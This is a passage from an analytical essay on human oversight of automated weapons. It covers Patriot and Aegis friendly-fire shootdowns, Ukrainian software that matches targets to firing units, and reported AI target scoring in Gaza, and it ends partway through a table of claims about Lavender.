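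In November 2026, the Department of War announced progress on the orchestrator and said it was building software to reduce operators' workload. Its statement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), included no workload measurements, but the department promised to publish the results when the competition ends. The armed forces are reorganizing without waiting for those results, as Vincent (2026) reported in September in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

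Directing drones by voice may also be less convenient in a busy headquarters, because the commander has to fit those orders between other conversations. Both OFFSET commanders said that talking with teammates added to their workload, especially when someone kept switching between asking for information and giving new tasks.

She also has to check that the software has interpreted her order correctly. If she says "Watch the market until dark", the software has to fill in which drones to send, how low they should fly and what counts as dark. If saying the order takes five seconds and checking the resulting plan takes 25, each intervention still takes 30 seconds, and fan-out in the original example is still 11. If she skips the check, fan-out rises to 61.

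## Supervising automatic air defense with Patriot and Aegis

Air-defense crews have worked since the 1980s under an arrangement that drone commanders are now moving toward, in which people set the rules and a machine carries them out within seconds, often before anyone can check its work. Two American systems are particularly well documented. Patriot is the Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles, and Aegis combines the radar, computers and missiles on many Navy warships. Crews using them have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, and official investigators have reconstructed several of these cases in detail.

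### Rules written in advance

Aegis was the Navy's first system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air attack. Crews control much of it through doctrine statements, which "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions", according to the Navy training text *Fire Control Systems*. For example, a hypothetical statement might have the ship fire at anything that flies toward it below 500 feet, faster than 500 knots, and without answering an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal to which friendly aircraft automatically reply with a code. Once the crew activates the statement, the ship fires at whatever meets the conditions unless the crew intervenes. The crew orders each shot if no such statement is active. Phalanx, a different ship-defense system, offers a similar choice. It either recommends a shot to its operators or, in automatic mode, fires,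 according to another training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*.

A doctrine statement approves a whole class of actions at once, like the island captain's order to jam any military radar on the far shore. But a Navy jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder would meet every condition in the invented statement.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator authorizes the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the human is on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defense systems, criticizes the automatic mode for being mostly all-or-none. He found that once the software was running, operators could influence its decisions at only a few points.

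Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to misidentify a target. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the war left the Army overconfident. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about automation in air defense, and 12 years later a member of an Army investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

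### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired, killing both airmen.

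The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the mistake to a combination of faults. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes it needed to check for one. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and had little idea what else was in the sky.

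The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, and even a minute is little time to query a headquarters through someone else's radio. Waiting was probably the best choice, because the Tornado's flight path was changing and the software would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

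After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track that the software reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, a battalion-level officer, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

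In the Tornado case, people made a decision using bad information, whereas in the F-18 case nobody meant to shoot. Under the standby rule, the switch that readied the launchers also let them fire, so an order to get ready worked as an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

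The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, still judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. With about 60 batteries deployed, they could have observed friendly aircraft up to 2.5 million times in total.

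Two mistaken engagements in 2.5 million opportunities is an error rate of less than one in a million. The true rate was probably higher, because the 2.5 million figure assumes that every aircraft flew past all 60 batteries, and none did. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements, so the two mistakes were 18 percent of the total. When nearly all aircraft are friendly, software can identify them correctly almost every time and still direct a worrying share of its engagements at friendly aircraft.

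### Why the crews could not supervise

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people are very bad at this. Someone who watches a reliable machine for weeks stops checking it. When something odd happens, they first have to work out what is going on, which may take the whole minute.

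He blames the Army much more than the crews. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the Army didn't cover this in operators' training. After 1991 it shortened that training and put less experienced people at the controls. Crews practiced set routines and passed by performing them correctly. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley quotes an Army board of inquiry that considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

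CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* lists users, technical design and organizations as influences on this kind of overtrust. Hawley finds fault with all three, but his most important conclusion concerns the organization. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. The Army could truthfully report that a human supervised every Patriot battery, but in his experience officials thought "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet that requirement.

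Hawley had argued this since 1992, so he had reason to see the shootdowns as proof, but the Defense Science Board reached a similar view. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic, that the Army trained operators to trust the software, and that this arrangement would have suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

I don't think a lack of vigilance explains the Tornado shootdown very well. The crew were watching the screen, saw the symbol and checked IFF. A more alert crew would have seen the same symbol and received no IFF reply either. They needed a reason to doubt the symbol, such as training on false alarms or a call from headquarters about jets on their way home. Vigilance matters more when the evidence of a mistake is already in front of the crew, as it was on an American cruiser in 1988.

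### Correct data on the Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack, and Captain Will Rogers ordered them to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard the airliner.

The ship's system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but operators reported that it was descending toward them. The airliner was also transmitting a civilian code. ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, notes that the official investigation corrected the earlier belief that the plane had used a military channel. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that sailors under combat pressure had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to Rogers.

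The airliner didn't answer radio warnings, which made it look more threatening. But according to *USS Vincennes Case Study*, the Navy later said that only one warning, sent by the nearby frigate USS Sides 40 seconds before the launch, was so clear that the pilot could not have thought it was for another aircraft. The Pentagon cleared Rogers based on what his crew had told him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also withdrew a letter of censure for an officer whom investigators had faulted for not adequately verifying the information he gave Rogers.

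On the Vincennes, the crew believed one another over a correct track, and people gave and approved an order to fire that the data did not warrant. The Patriot crew, by contrast, believed a wrong classification. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented either shootdown, because a person approved each one.

*Machine Failing* (2024) disputes the division between human and machine error. It attributes both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns partly to flaws in how the military develops software, and quotes a Navy review of a later collision that criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators. This seems right to me, because if stressed sailors can easily mistake a climbing aircraft for a descending one, the display is part of the problem. But the Vincennes crew had the correct information on board and could have saved the airliner by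 using it better, whereas the Patriot crew could not have learned from their screen, however carefully they read it, that the reported missile was a Tornado.

The value of human approval depends on what the person knows that the software doesn't. Suppose the software wrongly marks ten friendly aircraft as missiles. A crew in contact with headquarters might recognize nine of them, while a crew that has only the symbol may recognize none. But a cautious crew may also hold fire on real missiles. If it does so for one in 20, and its decisions are independent, it has about a 37 percent chance of letting through at least one of nine. The coalition in 2003 feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads, so commanders had good reason to worry about failing to fire as well as firing wrongly. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks.

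### Changes that lasted, and some that did not

After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. This lowered the risk of friendly fire but raised the risk that a ballistic missile would land before permission arrived. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily there were no more Iraqi missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, according to Hawley.

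The Army also added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question the software's classifications. It tested a Fire Coordination Center, where a larger team at battalion headquarters would take over from two people in a van. During that test, mistaken engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. Ten years later he reported that similar errors continued whenever tests departed from the script. The content of training had improved, but training was not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became really proficient.

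Fixing IFF has taken even longer. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted version had performed very poorly in 2003 and wondered why years of poor results in exercises had never led to a proper fix. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after takeoff, and that the Tornado have a cockpit warning for any IFF failure. The military has since introduced a newer version, Mode 5. In one joint exercise, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, found that some systems couldn't pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, so an aircraft could identify itself correctly to one unit without another unit finding out.

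### The Gettysburg, and three F-15s over Kuwait

The same weaknesses appeared together in the Red Sea in December 2024. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman against missiles and drones from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Just before midnight GMT on December 21, the cruiser fired two missiles at returning Navy F/A-18s. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

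The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated IFF and Link 16 failures in the weeks before the shootdown. The people on watch did not know IFF was not working, so they had no reason to distrust a missing reply. Some also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators described the crew's confidence in the two systems as "expectation and false belief".

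Unlike the Patriot crew in 2003, the Gettysburg's crew had evidence that could have corrected the machine. The Washington Times (2025) reported that "multiple data points" should have shown them the jets were friendly. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they also faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, not speaking up and relying too much on the ship's technology.

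The captain and his team also had little practice with the carrier group. The Gettysburg had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strike on Yemen. After the first radio report that the ship was shooting at friendly jets, the battle watch captain gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so a human on the loop would have had to react almost at once to keep the second jet out of danger.

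Part of the IFF problem affected Aegis ships in general. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software and has started 15 training initiatives. Blaming one captain would not have fixed the software on the other affected ships, and crews also needed to learn to speak up.

On March 1, 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aircrew survived. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* soon relayed reports that the missiles came from a Kuwaiti fighter responding to Iranian drones rather than from ground-based air defenses, though CENTCOM had not publicly confirmed this.

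Binnie (2026) reported in *Iran conflict 2026* that three men who said they were the pilots appeared on Iranian state television in June and claimed their F-5s had caused the confusion by entering Kuwaiti airspace. They had an obvious interest in taking the credit. If a Kuwaiti fighter did fire the missiles, the incident is poor evidence about automatic air defense, but it shows again that a trained person can mistake a friend for an enemy, even three times in a row.

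### From a patch of sky to a mosaic force

Automatic air defense divides the six decision steps between people and software. People set the task and release the launchers. Software detects the threat, works out how to intercept it and classifies it to estimate how dangerous it is. In automatic mode, the software also chooses whether to fire, and people can only stop it. On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, the captains still chose whether to fire but depended on their crews and equipment to estimate the threat.

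A mosaic commander would usually have more time than Patriot and Aegis crews, because she would approve a plan before her units set out, but her job would be much wider. Air defenders protect a fixed area or a group of ships from a few kinds of threat, which they can describe by speed, height and direction. Even so, Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were loose enough to include a Tornado jet. It would be harder to write criteria for a missile truck that looks like other trucks, somewhere behind a shore the commander has never seen. Her tasks might also change several times in a night, and each change could leave old criteria in force or give a familiar order a new effect, as the standby rule did in 2003.

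Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that an AI system's misclassification could spread through sensor networks and command chains before a person can stop it. Mosaic warfare is planned on the assumption that jamming will break up those networks, which might contain the mistake. But the jamming would also cut units off from anyone who could correct it, as the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was cut off. Clark and colleagues' proposal would make such isolation normal and give a junior leader planning software to cope with it, but that software can't supply missing information, such as the news that friendly jets are returning.

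Jamming also makes silence weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The Tornado did not answer an IFF query, the airliner did not answer the radio, and the Gettysburg's crew were relying on IFF equipment that did not work. In each case the lack of a friendly signal counted against the aircraft. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 contacts are hostile and never reply, and that 1 percent of the 990 friendly ones also fail to reply. About half of the silent contacts are then hostile. If jamming keeps half of the friendly ones from replying, only about 2 percent of the silent contacts are hostile. A rule that treats silence as a sign of attack might therefore be defensible until jamming starts and makes it disastrous, when the commander may no longer be able to reach her units to cancel it.

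## Matching targets to firing units by software in Ukraine

In Ukraine, software helps connect units that find targets with units that can hit them. The unit that finds a target often has no suitable weapon, unlike a Patriot battery, which has its own radar and missiles. This matching is the closest wartime counterpart to the auction in the mosaic proposal, and journalists have compared it to Uber, as Clark and colleagues did with their own system. But Ukrainian software mostly finds a weapon for one target at a time, while the mosaic software would draft a plan covering several tasks. Ukrainian officers also do more of the matching themselves than the comparison to Uber suggests.

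### From a sighting to a shot

In a traditional Western army, a company commander who needs artillery has to request it. *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, an article for the Australian Army by a British author who periodically observed Ukrainian forces over three years, describes the procedure. The officer in charge of the guns considers whether the target is worth revealing the guns' position, how much ammunition is left and who else needs it. If she agrees, a fire controller calls for the shells and warns the troops nearby.

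GIS Arta, which Ukrainian programmers developed before the 2022 invasion, shortens this process. According to New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia*, it takes in satellite images and reports from drones, observers with cell phones, and radars that trace enemy shells back to their guns. It also accounts for which munition suits the target, so it might match a mortar team to soldiers in the open and an artillery unit to a vehicle. It can direct several guns in different places at the same target.

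Accounts differ on whether GIS Arta assigns targets to firing units or only proposes the match. The Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, summarizing a May 2022 report in The Times, says the program selects the most suitable weapon. *Ukraine Conflict*, a trade-press article from the same year, says the software distributes requests for fire to the nearest available platforms. A gun commander who is short of shells or about to move can refuse a request but not a binding assignment.

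A rule that favors the nearest available unit can also leave out factors she would have considered. If the nearest drone crew has one drone left and another crew, four minutes farther away, has a dozen, sending the nearest crew saves four minutes but leaves that part of the front without a drone. Units in the mosaic auction would report their condition when they bid, which could prevent this if the report included ammunition and the software gave it enough weight.

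The Australian article is clearer about who has authority. Most Ukrainian batteries have replaced the fire controller with a drone team, and almost all drones upload their video to a common system, where anyone with the right credentials can watch it. A company under attack can request fire by dropping a pin on a map. Even without a request, officers at the brigade command post who see a target they want hit can direct the battery to open the video, fire and correct its aim. The battery commander probably has less room to refuse a brigade's order than a company's request.

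### How much faster

Published times vary widely, and many come from people with a reason to praise the software. Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an "Artillery Uber"* cites a NATO assistant secretary-general, and its *8th Corps pioneers "Uber" for strikes* relays a Ukrainian corps' account of its own tool. *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking* reports a claim by Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defense minister who once led the development of Delta, Ukraine's main battle-management system. Cooper's *….and now something entirely different…* gives times for Kropyva, another artillery program. Méheut and Konovalova (2026) reported *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* for The New York Times from command posts on the eastern front and got their figure from a battalion chief of staff.

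| Software | Earlier time | Time with software | What the time covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIS Arta | 20 minutes | 1–2 minutes | Receiving the location to starting the attack | The Times, via The Asia Business Daily |
| GIS Arta | Not given | 30–45 seconds at best | Acquiring the target to the fire mission | New America |
| GIS Arta | 20 minutes | Under 1 minute for some requests | Responding to a request | *Ukraine Conflict* |
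| "Artillery Uber" | 20 minutes for German and Dutch forces | 50 seconds | Preparing a PzH 2000 howitzer to fire | NATO official, via Euromaidan Press |
| Kropyva | 3 minutes | 1 minute | Engaging an unplanned target | Cooper |
| Delta | Up to 3 days | Minutes | Reporting a target to ordering a strike | 8th Corps, via Euromaidan Press |
| Delta | Days | About 2 minutes | The targeting cycle | Myronenko, via *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking* |
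| Delta | At least 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes | Reporting a position to firing the first rounds | Battalion officer, via Méheut and Konovalova |

The battalion officer's figure is the most useful because it comes from a user and has a clear start and end, but it is one officer's estimate, not a measured average. The times under a minute can't normally include the shell's flight, since an artillery shell takes about 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometers.

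The times reported from before the software was introduced are just as doubtful. Reports repeatedly give twenty minutes, including a Daily Kos post that says GIS Arta cut this to around 30 seconds, but several of them may have the same origin. The earlier time given for Kropyva is only three minutes, and any software looks better when it is compared with a slower procedure.

Software also gets credit for time that armies save by requiring fewer approvals. The 8th Corps spent its three days writing a report, passing it up the chain of command and waiting for a decision. An army could remove much of that delay by letting a junior officer approve the strike over the radio. Russian forces have done something similar. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* cites a Russian military journal's account of an officer who bypassed the artillery commander and sent requests straight to the batteries.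 It also describes improvised mortar platoons that needed no further clearance to fire.

### Delta and the drone units

Delta began as a digital map made by volunteers. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes how it grew into a set of linked applications for nearly the whole Ukrainian military. Janes reported that in August 2025 the defense minister said Delta would become the only source for data exchange in the armed forces. He also said the armed forces were using it to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day.

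Méheut and Konovalova describe how one regiment used Delta to attack a Russian soldier. Colored frames on the drone video marked Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue and objects that were hard to tell apart in orange. A red frame appeared around the soldier, who was running along a line of trees. A duty officer typed in the soldier's coordinates, which put a marker on a map that all nearby units could see, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. When the first drone missed, the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

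In this case the software spread the information, and a person brought in the additional teams. Delta's Target Hub module does more of the matching. When a scout or drone operator enters a target, the module lists the units available to hit it, and a command can then go to one of them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence adds in *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions* that users can rank targets and see which ones other units are already handling. The 8th Corps tested the module in combat for two months and reported the results itself.

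The US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta integrates "every single drone, every sensor and every shooting platform". That is probably an overstatement, because CSIS had earlier found that Delta and Kropyva shared data but weren't fully integrated, and units still build their own tools. In June 2026, the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *"Prometheus" brings firepower* (2026) announced a new system for coordinating artillery and tracking ammunition.

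AI now helps find the targets. CSIS, citing the defense ministry, reported that Avengers, Delta's recognition software, was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reported that the minister later put the AI's accuracy at 70 percent and its average detection time at 2.2 seconds. He may have meant that the software finds 70 percent of the equipment in view, which would leave people to look for the rest, or that 70 percent of its detections are correct, in which case people would have to catch about 3,600 mistakes a week before anyone fired. These are all government figures, and none of them measures how often the software marks a civilian car as a military vehicle.

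The recognition software depends on Ukraine's huge store of combat video. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta, but it won't get access to Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*).

Another part of Delta, Mission Control, began as a scheduling tool. Drone crews entered the time, place and purpose of each flight so that they wouldn't jam one another or compete for the same frequencies. In January 2026 the government announced Mission Control as a single system for planning and reporting all drone operations. *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that its data goes automatically into ePoints, a scheme that awards drone units points for verified kills and gives the top scorers priority for new equipment.

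The points can affect which targets crews choose, even if no software assigns the targets. Suppose a commander wants a crew to watch an empty bridge all night. If watching earns nothing and hitting a truck five kilometers away earns points, the crew has a reason to go after the truck. Whoever sets the points therefore helps set the force's priorities, much as the programmer of the mosaic auction would.

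Ukraine is also developing software that would do more of what Clark and colleagues had in mind. In June 2026 its defense AI chief said the advantage would go to the system that understands its data better and "proposes solutions" (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). A month later Ukraine revealed Marichka, an AI system meant to cut battle planning to minutes (Amir, 2026, *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*). Field tests began on September 25 for SPECTR, a chatbot that draws on Delta and is meant to help commanders plan attacks (Cross, 2026, *Battlefield Intelligence Analysis Drives Ukraine's SPECTR*). There is no good evidence yet of how well either system plans.

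### What people still decide

Commanders set the tasks and decide which units are available. Software helps generate options by showing which units could hit a target. People estimate the results and risk, with AI helping to identify what is on the video. They usually choose whether to strike and with what, and they adjust the plan, as the duty officer did after the first drone missed. Modern War Institute's *From Collection to Decision* describes a similar division of labor. Analysts check a drone's finding against other intelligence and mark it on the shared map. A battle captain then reviews the target and sends an attack drone.

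Each object on Delta's map has an image and details of the source, so an officer can check what it is and contact the person who reported it. For one Russian howitzer, Méheut and Konovalova saw a record of when Ukrainian forces first sighted it, how many times they had attacked it and with which units. This history is more useful than a single score because an officer can see from it that a target may already be disabled.

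Such checks take time, but often little compared with the time the software has saved. Suppose a target stays in place for ten minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. It will still be there after 20 minutes about 14 percent of the time, and after four minutes about 67 percent of the time. Adding a 30-second check to the four minutes lowers that to 64 percent. The delay matters more against a running soldier, who may reach cover within seconds, and makes almost no difference against a bunker.

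The human role could shrink. *Ukranian Drones* reports that some new Ukrainian drones can chase and strike a target without human involvement once they have locked on to it. A person still picks the target but may be unable to call off the attack. Dozens of units already use one model of autonomous drone, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy fears that AI may be leading battlefield decisions by 2027, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

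The other is remote control of guns. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026) describes a system that lets a command post plan fire missions and directly control howitzers at their positions. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Automated Artillery Fire Control System Based on KRIP-A System* reports the developer's claim that it cuts the ammunition needed to hit a target to 30 percent, but only the company vouches for this figure. If a command post can fire the guns, the gun crew may lose its chance to object that friendly soldiers have just moved into the target area.

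### When the links fail

Both armies jam constantly, although according to the Australian article some radio frequencies were always usable. Ukraine has coped mainly by connecting units through satellites. Each unit has its own terminal, placed away from its position, so that an enemy who detects the signal can't tell exactly where the unit is or what it does. Delta runs on servers abroad, where Russian missiles can't easily reach them, but it needs an internet connection. At the front, units usually get that connection through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service.

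A shared satellite service keeps most units connected most of the time, but they can all lose contact together. Suppose each of ten units has its own radio link, which fails 10 percent of the time independently of the others. All ten will be cut off at once only one time in ten billion. If they share a satellite service that fails 1 percent of the time, each unit has a more reliable connection, but all ten are cut off at once 1 percent of the time.

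Ukrainian units also interrupt their own communications, because the jammers that protect soldiers from Russian drones can interfere with Ukrainian drones too. A unit therefore often has to choose between protecting itself and striking. Before an attack, it might keep the frequencies clear for its drones, jam them while its soldiers cross open ground, and then clear them again. Matching software that didn't account for this schedule could send a drone into its own side's jamming.

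The article on Ukrainian practice compares three ways to coordinate such changes. A headquarters can direct every step, but it then becomes a single point of failure. By August 2025, Russian drones were systematically locating Ukrainian command posts and drone pilots, according to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. Units can instead follow standard drills, but these are hard to coordinate when the units can't see one another. A third option is to plan and rehearse the whole operation. Rehearsal has worked best in Ukraine, but units have to delay when conditions change, and they can't exploit a success beyond the planned objective.

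Delta tries to keep everyone on one network, and none of these methods relies on software to regroup units around whatever links survive, as context-centric C3 would. When contact fails, Ukrainian units fall back on what their leaders agreed in advance and on local initiative, which the army's culture doesn't always encourage. Military insiders told Euromaidan Press that junior officers worry about punishment for going against a superior. In ArmyInform's *A Commander does not need a detailed order* (2025), the armed forces' chief sergeant was still explaining that mission command is more than a formal term.

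Matei and Reed (2025) warn in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that a shared network can discourage initiative even when it works, because senior leaders are tempted to use it to micromanage. When the connection drops, their subordinates have had little practice at deciding for themselves.

The best argument for the mosaic design is that rehearsal can't give a company the new plan it needs when it has lost contact with its brigade and finds the enemy somewhere unexpected. Planning software on a local computer might help if it could run without servers abroad and had data on which nearby mortars and drones were still in contact. Ukraine's experience shows that soldiers will use matching software when they are connected, but it provides little evidence that software can reorganize units that have lost their connection.

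## Accepting risk on a machine's estimate in Gaza

Ukrainian officers can usually watch video of a target before ordering a strike. A mosaic commander reviewing a plan for 40 drones would have to rely much more on a percentage. Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, have said that the military approved large numbers of strikes in the Gaza war using software-generated scores and estimates. The Israeli military denies much of this. Its force was not a mosaic, since the software suggested targets instead of assembling units, and Hamas could not jam communications the way a major power could. But both the dispute and the mosaic proposal raise the question of how a commander can accept a risk she cannot measure herself.

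### Before the plan and after it

A mosaic commander accepts risk at two points. Before planning, she enters the risk she will tolerate for each task. She doesn't yet know which plans this will allow, because the software works that out afterward. If she requires at least a 75 percent chance of success and the software overrates every plan by 20 percentage points, it can offer her plans with a true chance of only 55 percent. Later she approves a plan after seeing its estimated chance of success and likely losses, which she can weigh against the value of the task. Those estimates come from the same software.

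A commander may accept risk to the mission, to her own force or to civilians. In the third mosaic wargame, Clark and colleagues found that players could match the strength of each force package to the risk they would tolerate. The mosaic team lost more platforms than the traditional team, but the lost platforms cost less than a third as much. The published results cover risk to the mission and to the force but include no figures for civilian harm.

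One entry for "tolerated risk" can't cover all three. Suppose the island captain has two plans for destroying the missile truck. The first has an 80 percent chance of success and a 2 percent chance of killing a villager, and she will probably lose six drones. The second has a 90 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of killing a villager, and she will lose one drone. Cheap drones let her choose the first plan, which is an advantage of a mosaic force. She will only know to choose it if the software reports the risk to the villagers separately.

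### Checking an 80 percent estimate

Estimates like these are calibrated if the stated chances match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 80 percent of the plans that software rates 80 percent likely to succeed should succeed. Weather forecasters can check their calibration because they forecast every day and soon find out whether it rained.

A commander has far fewer results to check a rating against. Suppose 14 of the first 20 plans rated at 80 percent succeed. If the rating is right and the results are independent, there is about a 20 percent chance of 14 or fewer successes. If the true chance of success is only 60 percent, there is a 25 percent chance of 14 or more, so the record is compatible with either rate. Telling 80 percent from 70 with reasonable confidence takes about 100 plans, and the enemy may have changed tactics by then.

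The results are also rarely independent. If 20 plans all assume that the enemy has one missile truck when it has three, their success tests that assumption only if the other two trucks had a chance to fire. And commanders reject plans with low ratings, so nobody learns how those would have turned out.

Picking the best-rated plan introduces another error. Suppose three plans each have a 70 percent chance of success, and the software's estimates are right on average but typically miss by 10 points in either direction. The highest of the three estimates will average about 78 percent. This overestimate tends to grow as the software compares more plans, unless its designers correct for it.

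Calibration alone is not enough. If 80 percent of all plans succeed, software that rates every plan at 80 percent is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

### Lavender and The Gospel

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use, while Lavender deals with people. The Israel Defense Forces describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts connect existing intelligence about members of armed groups (IDF 2024, updated October 2026).

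In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, six Israeli intelligence officers described something much closer to a targeting system (Abraham, 2024). They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender scored each person's likelihood of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, The Jerusalem Post reported. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing addresses could raise the score.

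In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), legal researcher Woodcock and computer scientist Rehak draw on journalists' investigations to describe a scoring scale from 1 to 100, with a threshold above which a person becomes a target. They say the software learned from a small number of confirmed militants and measured how closely everyone else resembled them. If so, somebody would have to test the scores against known cases before a score of 80 could mean an 80 percent chance that someone is a militant.

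The best-known claims about errors and review time come from Abraham's article. SiliconANGLE (2024) repeated a claim about permitted civilian deaths that an officer had made to The Guardian. Later that year, The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) offered much broader evidence. According to GDN Online, it drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select targets. AAP, an Australian news agency, summarized the Times article's findings on daily limits.

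| Claim from 2024 | Who made it | Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender made errors in about 10 percent of cases | Anonymous intelligence officers, via Abraham | Inclusion in the database is never enough to make someone a target |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man | One anonymous officer, via Abraham | Analysts must examine each target independently, and an authorized officer must approve it |
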